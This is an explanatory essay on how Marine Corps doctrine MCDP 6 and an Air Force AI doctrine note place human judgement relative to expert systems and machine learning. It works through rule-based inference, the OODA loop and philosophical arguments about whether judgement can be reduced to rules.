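# Judgement and the machine in US Marine Corps and Air Force doctrine: expert systems, autonomy and artificial intelligence

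## What military doctrine is, and what expert systems and autonomy are

Military doctrine is the officially approved principles that guide how an armed force fights. Each US service writes its own, and the Marine Corps and Air Force have taken different positions on whether a machine could do part of a commander's thinking. The Marine Corps publication *Command and Control* (1996) describes judgement as a purely human skill that nobody can reduce to rules. The Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lets commanders set the level of human judgement according to the risk.

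### Kinds of text, and how far they bind

Doctrine is something between a textbook and an order. An order tells a particular unit to do a particular thing, and a Marine who ignores it can face a court martial. Doctrine explains how a service thinks about a class of problems, and officers decide how to apply it to the case in front of them. In his foreword to *Command and Control*, General Charles Krulak, then Commandant of the Marine Corps (its most senior officer), promised no techniques or procedures, only broad guidance that "requires judgment in application". The Corps also uses this doctrine to explain what judgement is, so officers need judgement to apply that explanation.

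*Command and Control* is usually called MCDP 6 because it is number 6 in the Marine Corps Doctrinal Publications, the Corps's most general doctrine. MCDP 1, *Warfighting*, sets out the Corps's philosophy of war. *The MCDPs*, a Marine Corps Association overview of the series, describes numbers 2 to 6 as new manuals on the main functions of fighting, such as intelligence, logistics and planning. Lower-ranking publications cover detailed tactics and procedures. Krulak made MCDP 6 the authority for later doctrine, training, equipment and organisation in its field. Although Marines break no rule by disagreeing with it, a sentence in it about what computers cannot do can affect what the Corps buys and how it trains its lieutenants.

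The U.S. Air Force has a longer list. Its online doctrine library has two capstone texts at the top, one on the service as a whole and one on mission command (a term explained below). Below them are 28 more Air Force doctrine publications (AFDPs), on subjects from air defence to health services, followed by two doctrine notes. AFDPs are settled doctrine. Commanders should know them and have a reason for departing from them, but the decision remains theirs.

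A doctrine note carries less weight. The Air Force describes its AI note, AFDN 25-1, as "authoritative and informational, but not directive", meaning that the service stands behind the content and wants its people to know it, but does not require them to comply. *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025), a text from the Air Force's doctrine centre carried by JBSA News, similarly presented the note as a resource for airmen and as guidance on bringing AI into the service's core missions.

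A Defense Department directive is binding policy. The relevant one here, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapon systems and applies to every service. A weapons programme that skips a required review breaks the department's rules. Where doctrine and a directive conflict, the directive prevails.

The Marine Corps and Air Force texts give the considered opinions of two services that fight differently, from years when "artificial intelligence" meant different machines. The contrast between them is not a change of national policy between 1996 and 2025. The Air Force cannot amend Marine doctrine, and its note ranks below its own AFDPs.

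In order of date, the main texts are:

- 4 October 1996: MCDP 6, *Command and Control* (Marine Corps doctrine).
- 21 November 2012: Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Defense Department policy), which the department reissued on 25 January 2023.
- 4 April 2018: Change 1 to MCDP 6.
- 8 April 2025: AFDN 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence* (Air Force doctrine note).

Many copies of MCDP 6 carry the date 2018, but its content dates from 1996. The 2018 change made the wording gender-neutral, and Lieutenant General Robert Walsh, who signed it, certified that it affected no other content. When MCDP 6 says that judgement is beyond "any current artificial intelligence", it therefore means the artificial intelligence of 1996, before the period of modern machine learning. No later edition had replaced it by mid-September 2026, when the library entry for the publication, the U.S. Marine Corps'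 *MCDP 6* (1996), still had the label "Current".

### Command, control and mission command

Traditionally, both command and control pass from the commander down to subordinates. The joint dictionary that the American services shared in 1996 defined command as the lawful authority that comes with rank or assignment, and control as pressure on a group to make it respond as directed. In MCDP 6, the U.S. Marine Corps kept the idea of command as the exercise of authority but redefined control as feedback, meaning the flow of reports about what the action has done. The Corps took this sense of control partly from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of systems that use the results of their actions to adjust what they do next. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on, measures the room's temperature, and then keeps the heating on or switches it off depending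 on the measurement.

Command and control means deciding what a force should do, directing it, and adjusting as reports of the results come back. This information can come from any direction, including from the enemy's behaviour. On this view, the commander is part of the system, and the subordinates who report back sometimes know more than the commander does.

That last point is the reason for mission command, which means telling subordinates the task and its purpose and leaving them to choose how to carry it out. (MCDP 6 calls this "mission command and control".) Its opposite is detailed command, in which the senior officer tries to collect enough information to remove uncertainty, then prescribes the method as well. A commander using mission command accepts that much will stay unknown at headquarters, and leaves decisions to the people who can see the ground.

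MCDP 6 opens with a short story. A battalion commander, watching his platoons as symbols on a screen, notices a shallow valley that looks like a perfect approach and orders Second Lieutenant Rachel Connors to take her platoon up it. Connors, standing at the mouth of the valley in the rain, sees a wall of thorns. One of her squads has already found a good hidden route less than 200 yards further on, and she would have used it if the commander had given her the objective and let her choose the route. Later that day she is ordered to seize a hill after a scheduled bombardment, but nobody tells her why the hill matters. She reports that it is empty and that her platoon could simply walk up, but the bombardment goes ahead because it is in the plan.

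The second episode shows why a lieutenant must be told the purpose along with the task. Events can make a task pointless while the purpose still stands, and a lieutenant who knows the purpose can drop the task and still pursue the purpose. Connors cannot do this because she has been given only a hill and a time.

The Marine Corps treats detailed command and mission command as ends of a spectrum, and concedes that detailed command may suit procedural or technical tasks. It prefers mission command for the overall conduct of operations, while admitting that subordinates will sometimes do things their seniors did not expect. Because mission command spreads judgement across a force, down to second lieutenants and below, the question of which judgements a computer could take over extends well beyond those made by generals.

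### How an expert system works

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. They were the most prominent practical form of AI in the 1980s, and MCDP 6 mentions them by name.

An expert system usually has two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds rules, which programmers write by interviewing specialists about what they conclude from what they see. The inference engine is a general mechanism that contains no knowledge of the subject. It compares the rules with a list of known facts, finds a rule whose conditions all hold, adds that rule's conclusion to the list, and starts again. One rule's conclusion can satisfy another rule's condition, so short rules can form a chain of reasoning.

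Here is an invented knowledge base for identifying aircraft, far smaller than any real one:

1. If a contact is off the ground and moving, it is an aircraft.
2. If an aircraft stays within the same 200 metres for a minute, it is a helicopter.
3. If a helicopter does not answer the friendly identification signal, it is an enemy helicopter.
4. If five or more enemy helicopters lie along one line, the enemy is moving troops by helicopter.

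Suppose a sensor picks up a single contact 60 metres above the ground. It is moving, has stayed in the same small area for a minute, and does not answer the signal. On the first pass only Rule 1 applies, because Rule 2 requires an aircraft, which the list does not yet contain. The engine adds "aircraft". Rule 2 now applies, and the engine adds "helicopter". Rule 3 then adds "enemy helicopter". Rule 4 requires five enemy helicopters, so the engine stops.

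This is forward chaining, from facts to conclusions. An engine can also run backwards. It starts from a question (is this an enemy helicopter?), finds the rule that would answer it, and checks that rule's conditions one by one, requesting further facts only as needed. One lasting attraction of the method is that, in either direction, the program can print the rules it used in order, so a specialist can identify which step is wrong.

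The same Marine Corps story includes a case that the rules do not foresee. A wall screen at a headquarters shows heavy enemy helicopter traffic along a single route. The senior commander is alarmed, but also puzzled that helicopters would fly in such dreadful weather. The intelligence chief explains that his people have checked and found that the "helicopters" are a row of power lines. The lines give off a signal and swing in the wind, so the sensors registered them as aircraft.

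The engine misidentifies those power lines when it applies the four rules. The cables are off the ground and moving, so Rule 1 classifies each contact as an aircraft. They stay in place, so Rule 2 classifies them as helicopters. They do not answer the identification signal, so Rule 3 classifies them as enemy helicopters. There are more than five in a line, which under Rule 4 means the enemy is moving troops. Each step follows correctly from the one before, but Rule 1 is wrong because its author assumed that anything moving above the ground must be an aircraft, and no later rule lets the engine check that assumption.

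The story is fiction, written by Marines for Marines, and is not evidence about any real sensor, but it illustrates the logic soundly. A programmer can add a fifth rule, for example that contacts along a mapped power line are not aircraft, but only after someone like the intelligence chief has noticed that something is wrong. The new rule has a gap too, since a real helicopter may hover beside a power line. Adding rules does improve such a system. Whether the remaining gaps ever stop mattering depends on how varied the problem is, and few problems are as varied as war.

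### Systems that learn, and systems that act

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a learned classifier for the same job, engineers would collect thousands of recorded sensor signals, each with a label such as "helicopter" or "jet". The program starts with arbitrary internal numbers, predicts a label, compares it with the correct one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions it can label new signals. If the engineers gave it only kinds of aircraft to choose from, it will label the power lines as one of them, quite possibly with a high score. If they included enough examples of power lines, it may distinguish them from aircraft very well. The main weakness is now missing examples rather than missing rules, and engineers can no longer read the steps that led to a label.

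A language model is made by the same kind of fitting, applied to an enormous body of text. It is first trained to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. An officer could describe the odd row of contacts in ordinary words and ask what else might explain it. The model may well suggest power lines, even without a rule about them, because people have written about false sensor readings. It may also offer a wrong explanation in equally confident prose.

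The Marine Corps' claim that judgement cannot be reduced to rules applies differently to expert systems and learned systems. If the claim is true, an expert system cannot have judgement, because its builders put in only rules. The inference is less direct for a learned system, because nobody wrote its rules, but the finished model is still a procedure that a computer carries out step by step. "Rules" could mean only what a specialist could state, or it could mean anything a computer can execute. The claim is much stronger under the second meaning.

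The U.S. Air Force distinguishes automation from autonomy to describe how much a machine may do on its own. Its AI note defines automation as a machine's performance of a narrow, repetitive task that involves no choice. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out varied tasks towards several goals, within the authority that people have delegated to it. The technique a machine uses does not determine how much it may do on its own. A learned classifier may only put labels on a screen for an analyst to accept or reject. The four hand-written rules could print a warning for a duty officer, or an engineer could connect them to a missile launcher. The rules would make the same mistake about the power lines in both cases, but the duty officer could check the warning by looking outside before anyone acted on it.

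## Where Marine Corps doctrine places judgement in command and control

MCDP 6 treats judgement as the last step in making sense of a situation, when someone takes information that has already been sorted and checked and works out what it means. The U.S. Marine Corps bases this view on an argument about the nature of war. The publication's claims about computers take up only a few sentences and depend more on that argument than on any study of computers.

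### War as a complex system

The U.S. Marine Corps defines a complex system as one with many parts, each of which must act according to its own circumstances and, by acting, changes the circumstances of all the others. A boxer trading punches is part of a complex system, as is a patrol changing formation as it crosses open ground. In battle, two opposing forces, each a complex system, try to wreck each other.

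A system's complexity depends less on the number of its parts than on how they interact. A machine can have thousands of parts and still be merely complicated, because its designer fixed what each part does to the next. In a complex system, the interactions produce behaviour that nobody designed, and a very small cause can have a very large effect. The short story at the front of MCDP 6 gives an example. Somebody on a senior staff has decided that vehicles cannot cross a stretch of country and marked it "no-go", so hardly anyone watches it. An enemy armoured column drives through it in a rainstorm. Two helicopter pilots returning from an uneventful patrol happen to see the column, and within hours a whole Marine division is fighting a different battle from the one it had planned.

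The Corps concludes that a commander cannot control a battle as a chess player controls the board. The people in a battle are frightened and react to what each of them can see, and the commander does not control the enemy at all. The most a commander can hope for is the looser influence that holds a basketball team together. This fairly plainly implies, though the Corps does not spell this out, that war is not mechanical enough for a staff to write down the right response to each event in advance and have a program carry the responses out.

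How much complexity proves is less clear. The U.S. Marine Corps's end notes support this part of the theory largely with general books on the new science of complexity, such as M. Mitchell Waldrop's *Complexity* (1992) and Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994). These books make the comparison with living systems attractive, but they contain no measurements of battles. Unpredictability also limits people as much as machines. The weather is a complex system by the same definition, and computers forecast it several days ahead far better than any experienced sailor can. An enemy, unlike the weather, can hide and set traps, so the Corps's argument depends less on complexity in general than on the presence of an opponent who thinks.

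### Uncertainty, time and the OODA loop

The U.S. Marine Corps regards uncertainty as by far the greatest problem in command and control. Uncertainty here means doubt that blocks action or threatens to, and it involves more than missing facts. A commander may not know where an enemy column is or how many tanks it has. Even with those facts, the commander can only infer what the enemy intends to do. Even if that inference is correct, nobody can know which of many possible outcomes will follow, because the outcome depends on moves that neither side has yet made.

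Better sensors reduce uncertainty about facts the most and uncertainty about outcomes the least. The Corps says that collecting information can reduce uncertainty to a manageable level but never remove it, because fighting produces more. Each side's move creates a situation the other has not seen before.

Time is the other basic problem. A commander can usually learn more by waiting, but earlier reports go out of date and the enemy keeps acting. A headquarters under pressure can also absorb only so much information before it has to decide. In the story, Captain Jim Knutsen, who commands the lead helicopter, ought to report the column to the air support centre. But bad weather has kept him too low for reliable radio contact all day, he is nearly half an hour from his airfield, and the message would then have to pass through several headquarters before it reached anyone in the column's path.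 He instead lands in a clearing next to an infantry company that the enemy will soon reach, and tells its commander in person.

The Corps calls this tension between reducing uncertainty and acting quickly perhaps the most important point in its opening chapter. The manual uses the OODA loop (observation, orientation, decision, action), a model devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd, to describe how commanders deal with it. A commander takes in information about the situation, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. The action changes the situation, so the commander has to observe again. Every commander in a force runs such a loop, each at a different speed and with a different view of the situation.

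The side that completes its loops faster gains a growing advantage. By the time the slower side acts, the situation it was responding to has passed, so each action fits less well than the last. Speed matters only relative to the other side's, and the Corps adds that commanders must sometimes be patient, because a quick action can still be pointless.

Marine Corps doctrine places judgement in the orientation step of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, where people make "estimates, assumptions, analyses, and judgments" to form one mental picture. Judgement therefore comes before the decision and mainly produces a view of what is happening. Computers speed up observation (more sensors) and action (faster orders), which leaves orientation as the slow part of the loop. A force that believes speed wins battles then has a strong reason to automate the step that its doctrine reserves for people.

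### One report at four levels

The information hierarchy describes in more detail how observation becomes orientation. It has four levels (raw data, processed data, knowledge and understanding) and three activities that move information from one level to the next. The pilots' sighting can illustrate each level.

*Raw data* are signals that nobody has yet interpreted. The U.S. Marine Corps counts an eyeball as a sensor, like a radar or a satellite. Here, the raw data are the shapes and movement two pilots see through heavy rain. If the radio had worked, the signal between the aircraft and the ground would also have been raw data.

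*Processing* puts the signals into a form that people can read. It includes translating, formatting, collating and plotting. Knutsen is processing when he marks the enemy's position and direction of movement on the infantry captain's map. The Corps regards this as essentially "rote application of procedure" and is willing to let machines do it, since they are often faster and more efficient than people. Its example is a fax machine that turns bits into readable text. Processing adds some value, but it does not establish whether the report is true, and a symbol on a map looks just as definite whether the sensor saw a tank or a tractor.

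*Cognition* turns processed data into knowledge. Someone has to judge a report's reliability and importance, then combine it with other reports. At the air wing's headquarters, several staff members try to do this with a computer. Corporal Kelly Davis calls up sightings of enemy armour over the last 48, 24 and 12 hours, then artillery positions, road and rail use, and radio traffic. She also calls up sightings of mobile air defence vehicles, because these usually indicate where the enemy's main body is.

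That last inference is an if-then rule of the kind an expert system could hold. The Corps accepts that some cognition works this way and writes that expert systems and artificial intelligence "can assist with cognition to a certain extent", for example by combining pieces of processed data. In the story, the software goes further and produces what the staff call a template, an estimate of where the enemy might be and might go. Each template has a reliability score. The highest Davis has seen is 45 per cent, and most are in the twenties and thirties. The Corps still considers cognition mainly a human activity because it sees cognition as an act of learning.

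*Judgement* turns knowledge into understanding. At this level a person combines separate bodies of knowledge, filling the gaps by intuition, to form a complete picture that explains why things are happening and what may come next. The infantry captain, Ed Takashima, does this while Knutsen is still drawing on the map. He sees that the enemy has come through ground nobody was watching, and that his mission, which his superiors wrote for a different enemy, no longer makes sense. But the mission's larger aim was to find and destroy the main enemy force. His battalion can still achieve that aim, much further south, if it turns 90 degrees in time to catch the column at the small town of Culverin Crossroads.

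Some of this came from Takashima's knowledge of what his commanders wanted, and some from a map exercise he and Knutsen had done the previous year, in which they had swung a regiment round to hit an enemy in the flank. None of it was in the pilots' report. The Corps gives machines no part in this step. Its 1996 text describes judgement as "beyond the capability of any current artificial intelligence or expert system".

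Each move up the hierarchy reduces the number of separate things a commander has to consider. The Corps treats this as essential because the raw signals describing even a small battle would overwhelm anyone who had to consider them one at a time. Its staffs are supposed to bring information as close to its final form as they can, but commanders "will have to make the final judgments themselves".

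### Pictures, and what they leave out

The U.S. Marine Corps prefers to present this nearly finished information as an image, or mental picture of the situation. It holds that people think in pictures more readily than in lists of facts and take pictures in faster. In the story, a new intelligence officer begins his briefing with the expected rainfall, and the colonel cuts him off. The colonel wants to know whether the attack helicopters can fly and whether his tanks will sink in the mud.

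A person's image of a situation contains interpretation as well as fact, so it reflects their training, experience and preconceptions. When new information contradicts the image, the person has to check or rebuild all of it, which is hard to do under fire. An enemy can exploit this by feeding a commander information that fits a false image.

Senior commanders also get most of their information second-hand. Someone who sees an event has a sense of how clear the view was, but that sense is usually lost as the report goes up the chain. Each person who passes the report on also changes and delays it slightly. The Corps thinks good displays make the loss of doubt more dangerous, because information that looks impressive also looks reliable. The percentage attached to each template in the story is a sensible response because it restores some of the missing doubt, though a reader still has to trust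 the calculation behind the number.

Commanders need a close view of the action, an overall view and some idea of how things look to the enemy commander, and no single position gives them all three. The Corps therefore tells senior officers to leave the command post and go to the critical place, which may be the front line or a room where pilots are describing what they saw. When they cannot go, they can send somebody they trust to look and report directly, a method the Corps calls a directed telescope.

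Takashima uses one later in the battle. A nervous lieutenant on his right reports activity in the woods where a friendly company ought to be. Takashima checks his electronic map, which shows the positions of friendly radios, and the company is not on it. Either the company is badly lost or somebody has keyed the wrong code into all its transmitters, and he cannot tell which from the map. The lieutenant may also be exaggerating, or there may be a real attack. Takashima cannot leave his own fight, so he sends his most experienced sergeant to find out.

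### Two claims about machines and judgement

The U.S. Marine Corps reserves judgement for people in two neighbouring sentences, which make separate claims that are easily confused. One claim is about "any current" artificial intelligence, so it can go out of date. Anyone can test it again by giving a newer machine the same work. If that machine succeeded, the sentence would still be true of the machines that existed when it was written, but it would no longer be useful as guidance.

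The other claim, if correct, applies to any future list of rules as well as to present ones. The Corps writes, "Judgment simply cannot be reduced to procedures or rules (no matter how complex)". With the words in brackets, it answers the obvious reply that programmers have not yet written enough rules.

Neither claim implies the other. Judgement might be reducible to rules that nobody had managed to write by 1996, in which case the remark about machines of the time was right but the claim of principle is wrong. Or people might never be able to write judgement down as rules, but a machine might acquire it another way, such as by learning from examples. The claim of principle could then still be true of rules that people write, but it would not show that a machine can't do the commander's job.

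The Corps also calls judgement "a purely human skill". This may be an observation that only people have had the skill so far, or a definition under which nothing a machine does can count as judgement, even if the machine reaches the same picture of the battle as Takashima and does so sooner. The definition would settle whether machines can exercise judgement, but it would not help a commander decide whether to use the machine.

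The text gives little direct support for either claim. An end note gives a source for the hierarchy's four levels, but the sentences on judgement and artificial intelligence have no note. The best support comes from the earlier argument about war. If every situation is new and an intelligent enemy is working to make it so, whoever writes the rules will always have left something out. That is a reasonable ground for distrusting a fixed set of rules, but it is weaker as proof that no procedure could cope, because Takashima had not met this situation before either.

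The doctrine's first chapter draws a less absolute line, sorting tasks by who or what can do them. Guiding a missile in flight takes such speed and precision that only a computer can do it. Guiding an aircraft on its final approach to landing follows rules. Devising tactics and strategy may call for "such a degree of judgment and intuition" that only skilled and experienced people can do it. Here the boundary depends on how much judgement a task needs, so it can move as machines improve. That is harder to say of a boundary based on principle.

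### What procedures and equipment are for

The practical advice in chapter 3 of MCDP 6 follows from this division. The U.S. Marine Corps uses "procedure" to mean a specific sequence of steps for a specific task. Command and control as a whole is a process, a looser collection of related activities that may include procedures. Officers can therefore follow a checklist to lay out an operations centre, but they should not expect one for winning a battle.

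Under Marine Corps doctrine, procedures apply "only to rote or mechanical tasks". They help several people coordinate repetitive work, and they save time and attention. The Corps quotes the British military writer Richard Simpkin, who held that procedures exist to free human judgement "for the tasks only it can perform". Procedures do harm when officers apply them blindly to unsuitable work. The Corps wants procedures simple enough to carry out quickly under extreme stress, with room to expand if there is time. It considers it a bad idea to rely on elaborate procedures that people try to shorten in an emergency, because time is nearly always short.

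The Corps applies the same division to equipment. It says machines should take over routine functions that they perform more efficiently, so that people can concentrate on work that needs judgement and intuition. It would like information to enter the system automatically and come out as pictures. It expects technology to reduce the number of people in a headquarters, but denies that the purpose is to reduce people's role in command.

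The 1996 doctrine even allows machines to help with judgement and intuition, provided that nobody tries to replace "the person who can think with the machine that cannot". It therefore never banned computers from the top level of the hierarchy. A program could suggest other explanations for an odd row of sensor contacts, as long as a person remained responsible for working out what was going on. The Corps does not explain how to tell when assistance has become replacement, though this was perhaps not a pressing question when the best software available produced a guess with a score of 45 per cent.

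Commanders can rely on equipment too much or fail to make full use of it. The Corps warns about over-reliance at greater length and more vividly than about under-use. Technology can overload a commander with information and encourage the belief that certainty is possible in war. A complicated system gives the enemy more to jam, watch or break into, and can also fail on its own. With position-locating equipment, an officer who can follow every squad on a screen will want to direct them all. The Corps asks for more discipline from users as the equipment improves. Lieutenant Connors, ordered into the thorns, curses the position-locating system but then decides that the fault lies in how people are using it.

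The warning about under-use gets much less space, but the story includes some examples of useful tools. Davis can get satellite pictures and tactical reports in seconds, partly through an unauthorised route that she wasn't taught to use but that nobody complains about. The wing commander uses weather images to work out when her aircraft can take off. A headquarters that refused such tools out of respect for human intuition would also be going against this doctrine.

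### Where the theory came from

In its end notes, the U.S. Marine Corps credits the hierarchy to Jeffrey Cooper, citing an unpublished June 1993 paper from the company SRS Technologies, *The Coherent Battlefield—Removing the "Fog of War"*, and a presentation he gave at Marine Corps headquarters in January 1995. The fog of war is the traditional phrase for everything a commander cannot see or be sure of. Although the paper's title refers to removing this uncertainty, the central argument of the Marine Corps book is that it will never go away.

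The borrowing is easier to understand alongside another source, the historian Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985), which is quoted at the start of MCDP 6's second chapter. Van Creveld argued that an organisation with too little information for its task can only increase its capacity to process information, or redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. The hierarchy describes what happens to information in either case. Hopes of removing the fog of war depend on the first option. The Corps chose the second, in the form of mission command, and so had less need of machines intended to provide certainty.

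The U.S. Marine Corps draws on more of Boyd's work than the four-step loop. It cites his unpublished 1987 lecture notes, *An Organic Design for Command and Control*, for the idea of control as feedback and the idea that people who share experience can cooperate with very little explicit communication. The Marine Corps History Division now holds his papers as the *John Boyd Collection*, which covers 1927 to 1999, and has put about 70 per cent of it online.

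Many American defence thinkers in the 1990s spoke of a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, networks and precise weapons would change how wars are fought and might let one side see nearly everything on the battlefield. The Marines were sceptical. In testimony published by the Marine Corps Association, a Marine witness spoke to a group of Representatives about "the so called Revolution in Military Affairs" and drew on his own experience of combat. He then discussed the Corps's view of the nature of war and its philosophy of command and control, and turned to its equipment programmes only at the end.

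MCDP 6 has the same order of priorities. It says that many earlier hopes of a decisive technical leap failed because of unexpected complications and enemy countermeasures. It also says that improvements in technology, organisation and procedure have not eased the demands of command "at all and probably never will", because forces have spread out and war has grown more complex about as fast as those improvements were made. MCDP 6 gives no detailed evidence for this strong historical claim. The Corps's statement about judgement and artificial intelligence appeared during this dispute and was partly meant to tell Marines which side their service was on.

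### Whether cognition and judgement are separate steps

In the hierarchy, machines have a role in cognition but almost none in judgement. This division works only if cognition and judgement are different activities, and the Corps's own account gives reason to doubt that they are.

Knutsen reports an enemy battalion in the middle of the Marines' zone, on ground that vehicles supposedly cannot cross. Takashima would have thought almost anyone else who told him this was crazy or lost, but he believes Knutsen because he has known him for years. Under the hierarchy, assessing a report's reliability is part of producing knowledge, so it falls under cognition. Yet weighing an improbable claim against the character of the man who makes it is as good an example of judgement as anything Takashima does afterwards.

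Judging relevance raises the same problem. The U.S. Marine Corps wants its information systems to filter reports, which it defines as assessing their value and removing those that are not pertinent or important. It adds that this demands vision from the commander and understanding from subordinates, who must recognise critical information. The hierarchy is therefore circular, because people need some understanding of the battle to select the knowledge from which they are supposed to build their understanding.

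In the story they also run out of order. Knutsen's co-pilot realises that the vehicles are not friendly before anyone has formatted or plotted anything. Knutsen, who knows the ground plan, sees that the column threatens the whole operation. His first instinct is to attack it, but a feeling that something is wrong makes him turn away to avoid being seen. Judgement has begun within seconds of the first raw data. It had also affected which data was collected, since the sensors missed the column because somebody had already judged the ground impassable, and so a conclusion at the top of the hierarchy determined which signals entered at the bottom.

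Critics have made this point about a similar scheme in information science, a pyramid that rises from data through information and knowledge to wisdom. In *Data Is More Than Knowledge* (1999), Ilkka Tuomi argued that the order should be reversed, because people need knowledge before they can decide what to record as data. In *The Knowledge Pyramid* (2009), Martin Frické argued that the pyramid is logically unsound and encourages organisations to collect data without a question in mind, in the hope that knowledge will emerge. Frické's second complaint applies less to the Corps, which repeatedly warns against collecting data for their own sake, but Tuomi's objection applies fully.

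The Marine Corps concedes that the boundaries between the levels of its hierarchy are often unclear. In the endnotes it describes any division of command and control into neat sequential steps as "partly artificial", and says it chose the OODA loop because many Marines already knew it. The hierarchy is still useful as advice to a staff officer. The officer with the rainfall figures can see from it that he has not finished his work, and in a real headquarters different people often do handle the plotting, the analysis and the final assessment.

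It is much less reliable as a guide to what a computer can do. If judgement enters wherever somebody decides what to look for, what to believe and what to leave out, then software that filters reports for a commander is already working on matters of judgement, even though the manual classes this as help with cognition. The power lines that the sensors misidentified as helicopters show how hard it is to separate judgement from cognition. When the intelligence chief had the contacts checked, he was assessing the reliability of processed data, a task at the level where the Corps lets artificial intelligence assist. A moment later in the story, the general listening to him reflects that war still comes down to intuition and judgement.

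## Can judgement be written as rules? The test of expert systems

The Marine Corps's case against expert systems is short when set out as premises:

1. An expert system works by applying explicit rules.
2. Nobody can reduce judgement to explicit rules.
3. Therefore an expert system cannot exercise judgement.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Line 1 is true by definition, so the argument depends on line 2. The Corps offers little support for it beyond the observation that every battle is new. By 1996 philosophers and critics of AI had worked out better reasons to accept line 2, and the Pentagon had spent a decade finding out how much rules could do in practice.

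### Why rules might run out

The oldest difficulty with writing judgement as rules is a regress, which Immanuel Kant described in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A rule specifies what to do in a certain kind of case, but people must still recognise whether the case in front of them is of that kind. Another rule could help them do so, but they would then have to recognise when that rule applies, and so on without end. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent which people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. The battalion commander who ordered Lieutenant Connors into the thorns had a sound rule, that a shallow valley hides advancing troops, but he was wrong to think it applied to this valley.

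Ludwig Wittgenstein sharpened the regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2, writes 996, 998, 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and sincerely believes he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can misread that explanation too. Real pupils rarely get stuck like this. Wittgenstein answered that following a rule ultimately depends on training and shared habit, not on a further interpretation.

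An inference engine needs no further rule for applying its rules. Its circuits match the word "helicopter" in a condition with the same word in a list of facts, and the regress ends in that mechanism, much as Wittgenstein's ends in training. The difficulty comes earlier, when a person or a sensor has to apply the word to a swinging cable. Rules therefore cannot do the whole job alone, but this does not show that only a human being can do the rest.

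Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. This is a practical problem for expert systems, because their builders get the rules by asking specialists. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), a history of work funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes how the problem persisted. In a programme that began in 1997, teams of trained engineers wrote about 10,000 logical statements a year. They lacked the subject knowledge to work quickly, and the specialists who had it could not write the logic.

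DARPA then tried to have experts enter their knowledge without engineers. After a short course on a new authoring tool, four biologists each entered the contents of one section of a college textbook on cell biology, and another biologist judged the system's answers to test questions mostly correct. This was a success, but a textbook contains only the knowledge that biologists have already put into words.

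Polanyi's point also has a limit. A skilled person's inability to state a rule does not prove that no rule exists, as one of his own examples shows. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed. Hardly any of them know this, and knowing it would not help a beginner. But physicists can write the rule as a formula, and an engineer can use it to build a bicycle that balances itself.

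The remaining argument came from within AI, where John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem in 1969. A program that reasons in logic must be told both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. If a company crosses a river, its position changes but its radio frequency and its commander's name do not, and the program cannot deduce those last two facts from logic alone. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need to write up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged.

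Researchers have largely solved this narrow version. STRIPS, a planner built for a mobile robot called Shakey, used a list of each action's effects and treated everything else as unchanged. Fikes and Garvey explain that this suited a simple world that the program could observe completely and in which only the robot changed anything. That last condition does not hold against an enemy, who also changes things.

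Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett saw a wider problem behind the technical one, that of telling what matters. In a 1984 essay he imagined a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot works through one consequence after another, including whether its action will change the colour of the walls, until the bomb goes off. Telling it to ignore irrelevant consequences does not help, since it must then check each one for relevance. In the Marines' story, rain usually matters because it slows vehicles down and grounds aircraft, but that day it mattered most because it hid an armoured column. A staff officer could write that down as a rule afterwards, but no list made beforehand would cover every such case.

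### The Dreyfus model of skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking AI since the 1960s. In 1980 he and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, wrote a short report at Berkeley with money from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) argued that adults who learn from an instructor progress from abstract principles to concrete cases, the reverse of what people usually suppose. It used pilots as one of its main examples.

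A *novice* learns features that anyone can recognise without experience, and rules that link those features to actions. A novice pilot reads an instrument, or sees how far the horizon has tilted, and moves the controls as the rule prescribes.

*Competence* comes after practice in real situations. The pilot starts to notice recurring patterns, which the brothers call aspects, such as being high on the approach to landing, being close to a stall, or pointing at a dangerous angle to the direction of travel. An instructor teaches aspects by pointing out clear examples, because they can't be taught by listing features. The pilot then follows guidelines for correcting each one, but treats them all as equally important.

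With *proficiency* the pilot sees a whole situation in terms of a goal, so some aspects seem more important than others. A pilot intent on landing attends to height and angle and ignores the ground beyond the far end of the runway. If the approach goes badly and the pilot considers climbing away to try again, that ground becomes important. The pilot still relies on a memorised principle, or maxim, to decide what to do.

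The *expert* no longer needs the maxim. The pilot has met so many situations that each new one prompts a response without deliberation. Pilots at this stage report that they no longer feel they are flying an aeroplane, only that they are flying. They fly worse if they start thinking about what they are doing.

*Mastery* is a state of complete absorption that experts sometimes reach, and it adds no higher mental capacity. The attention they once used to monitor themselves goes into the performance. Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) still has the learner begin with features that can be recognised without experience.

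In this model an expert system works like a novice, applying rules to features it can identify without context. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers wrote that when a programmer presses an expert for rules, the expert goes back to a beginner's rules, which the expert remembers but no longer uses. A program built from such interviews might become competent but not expert.

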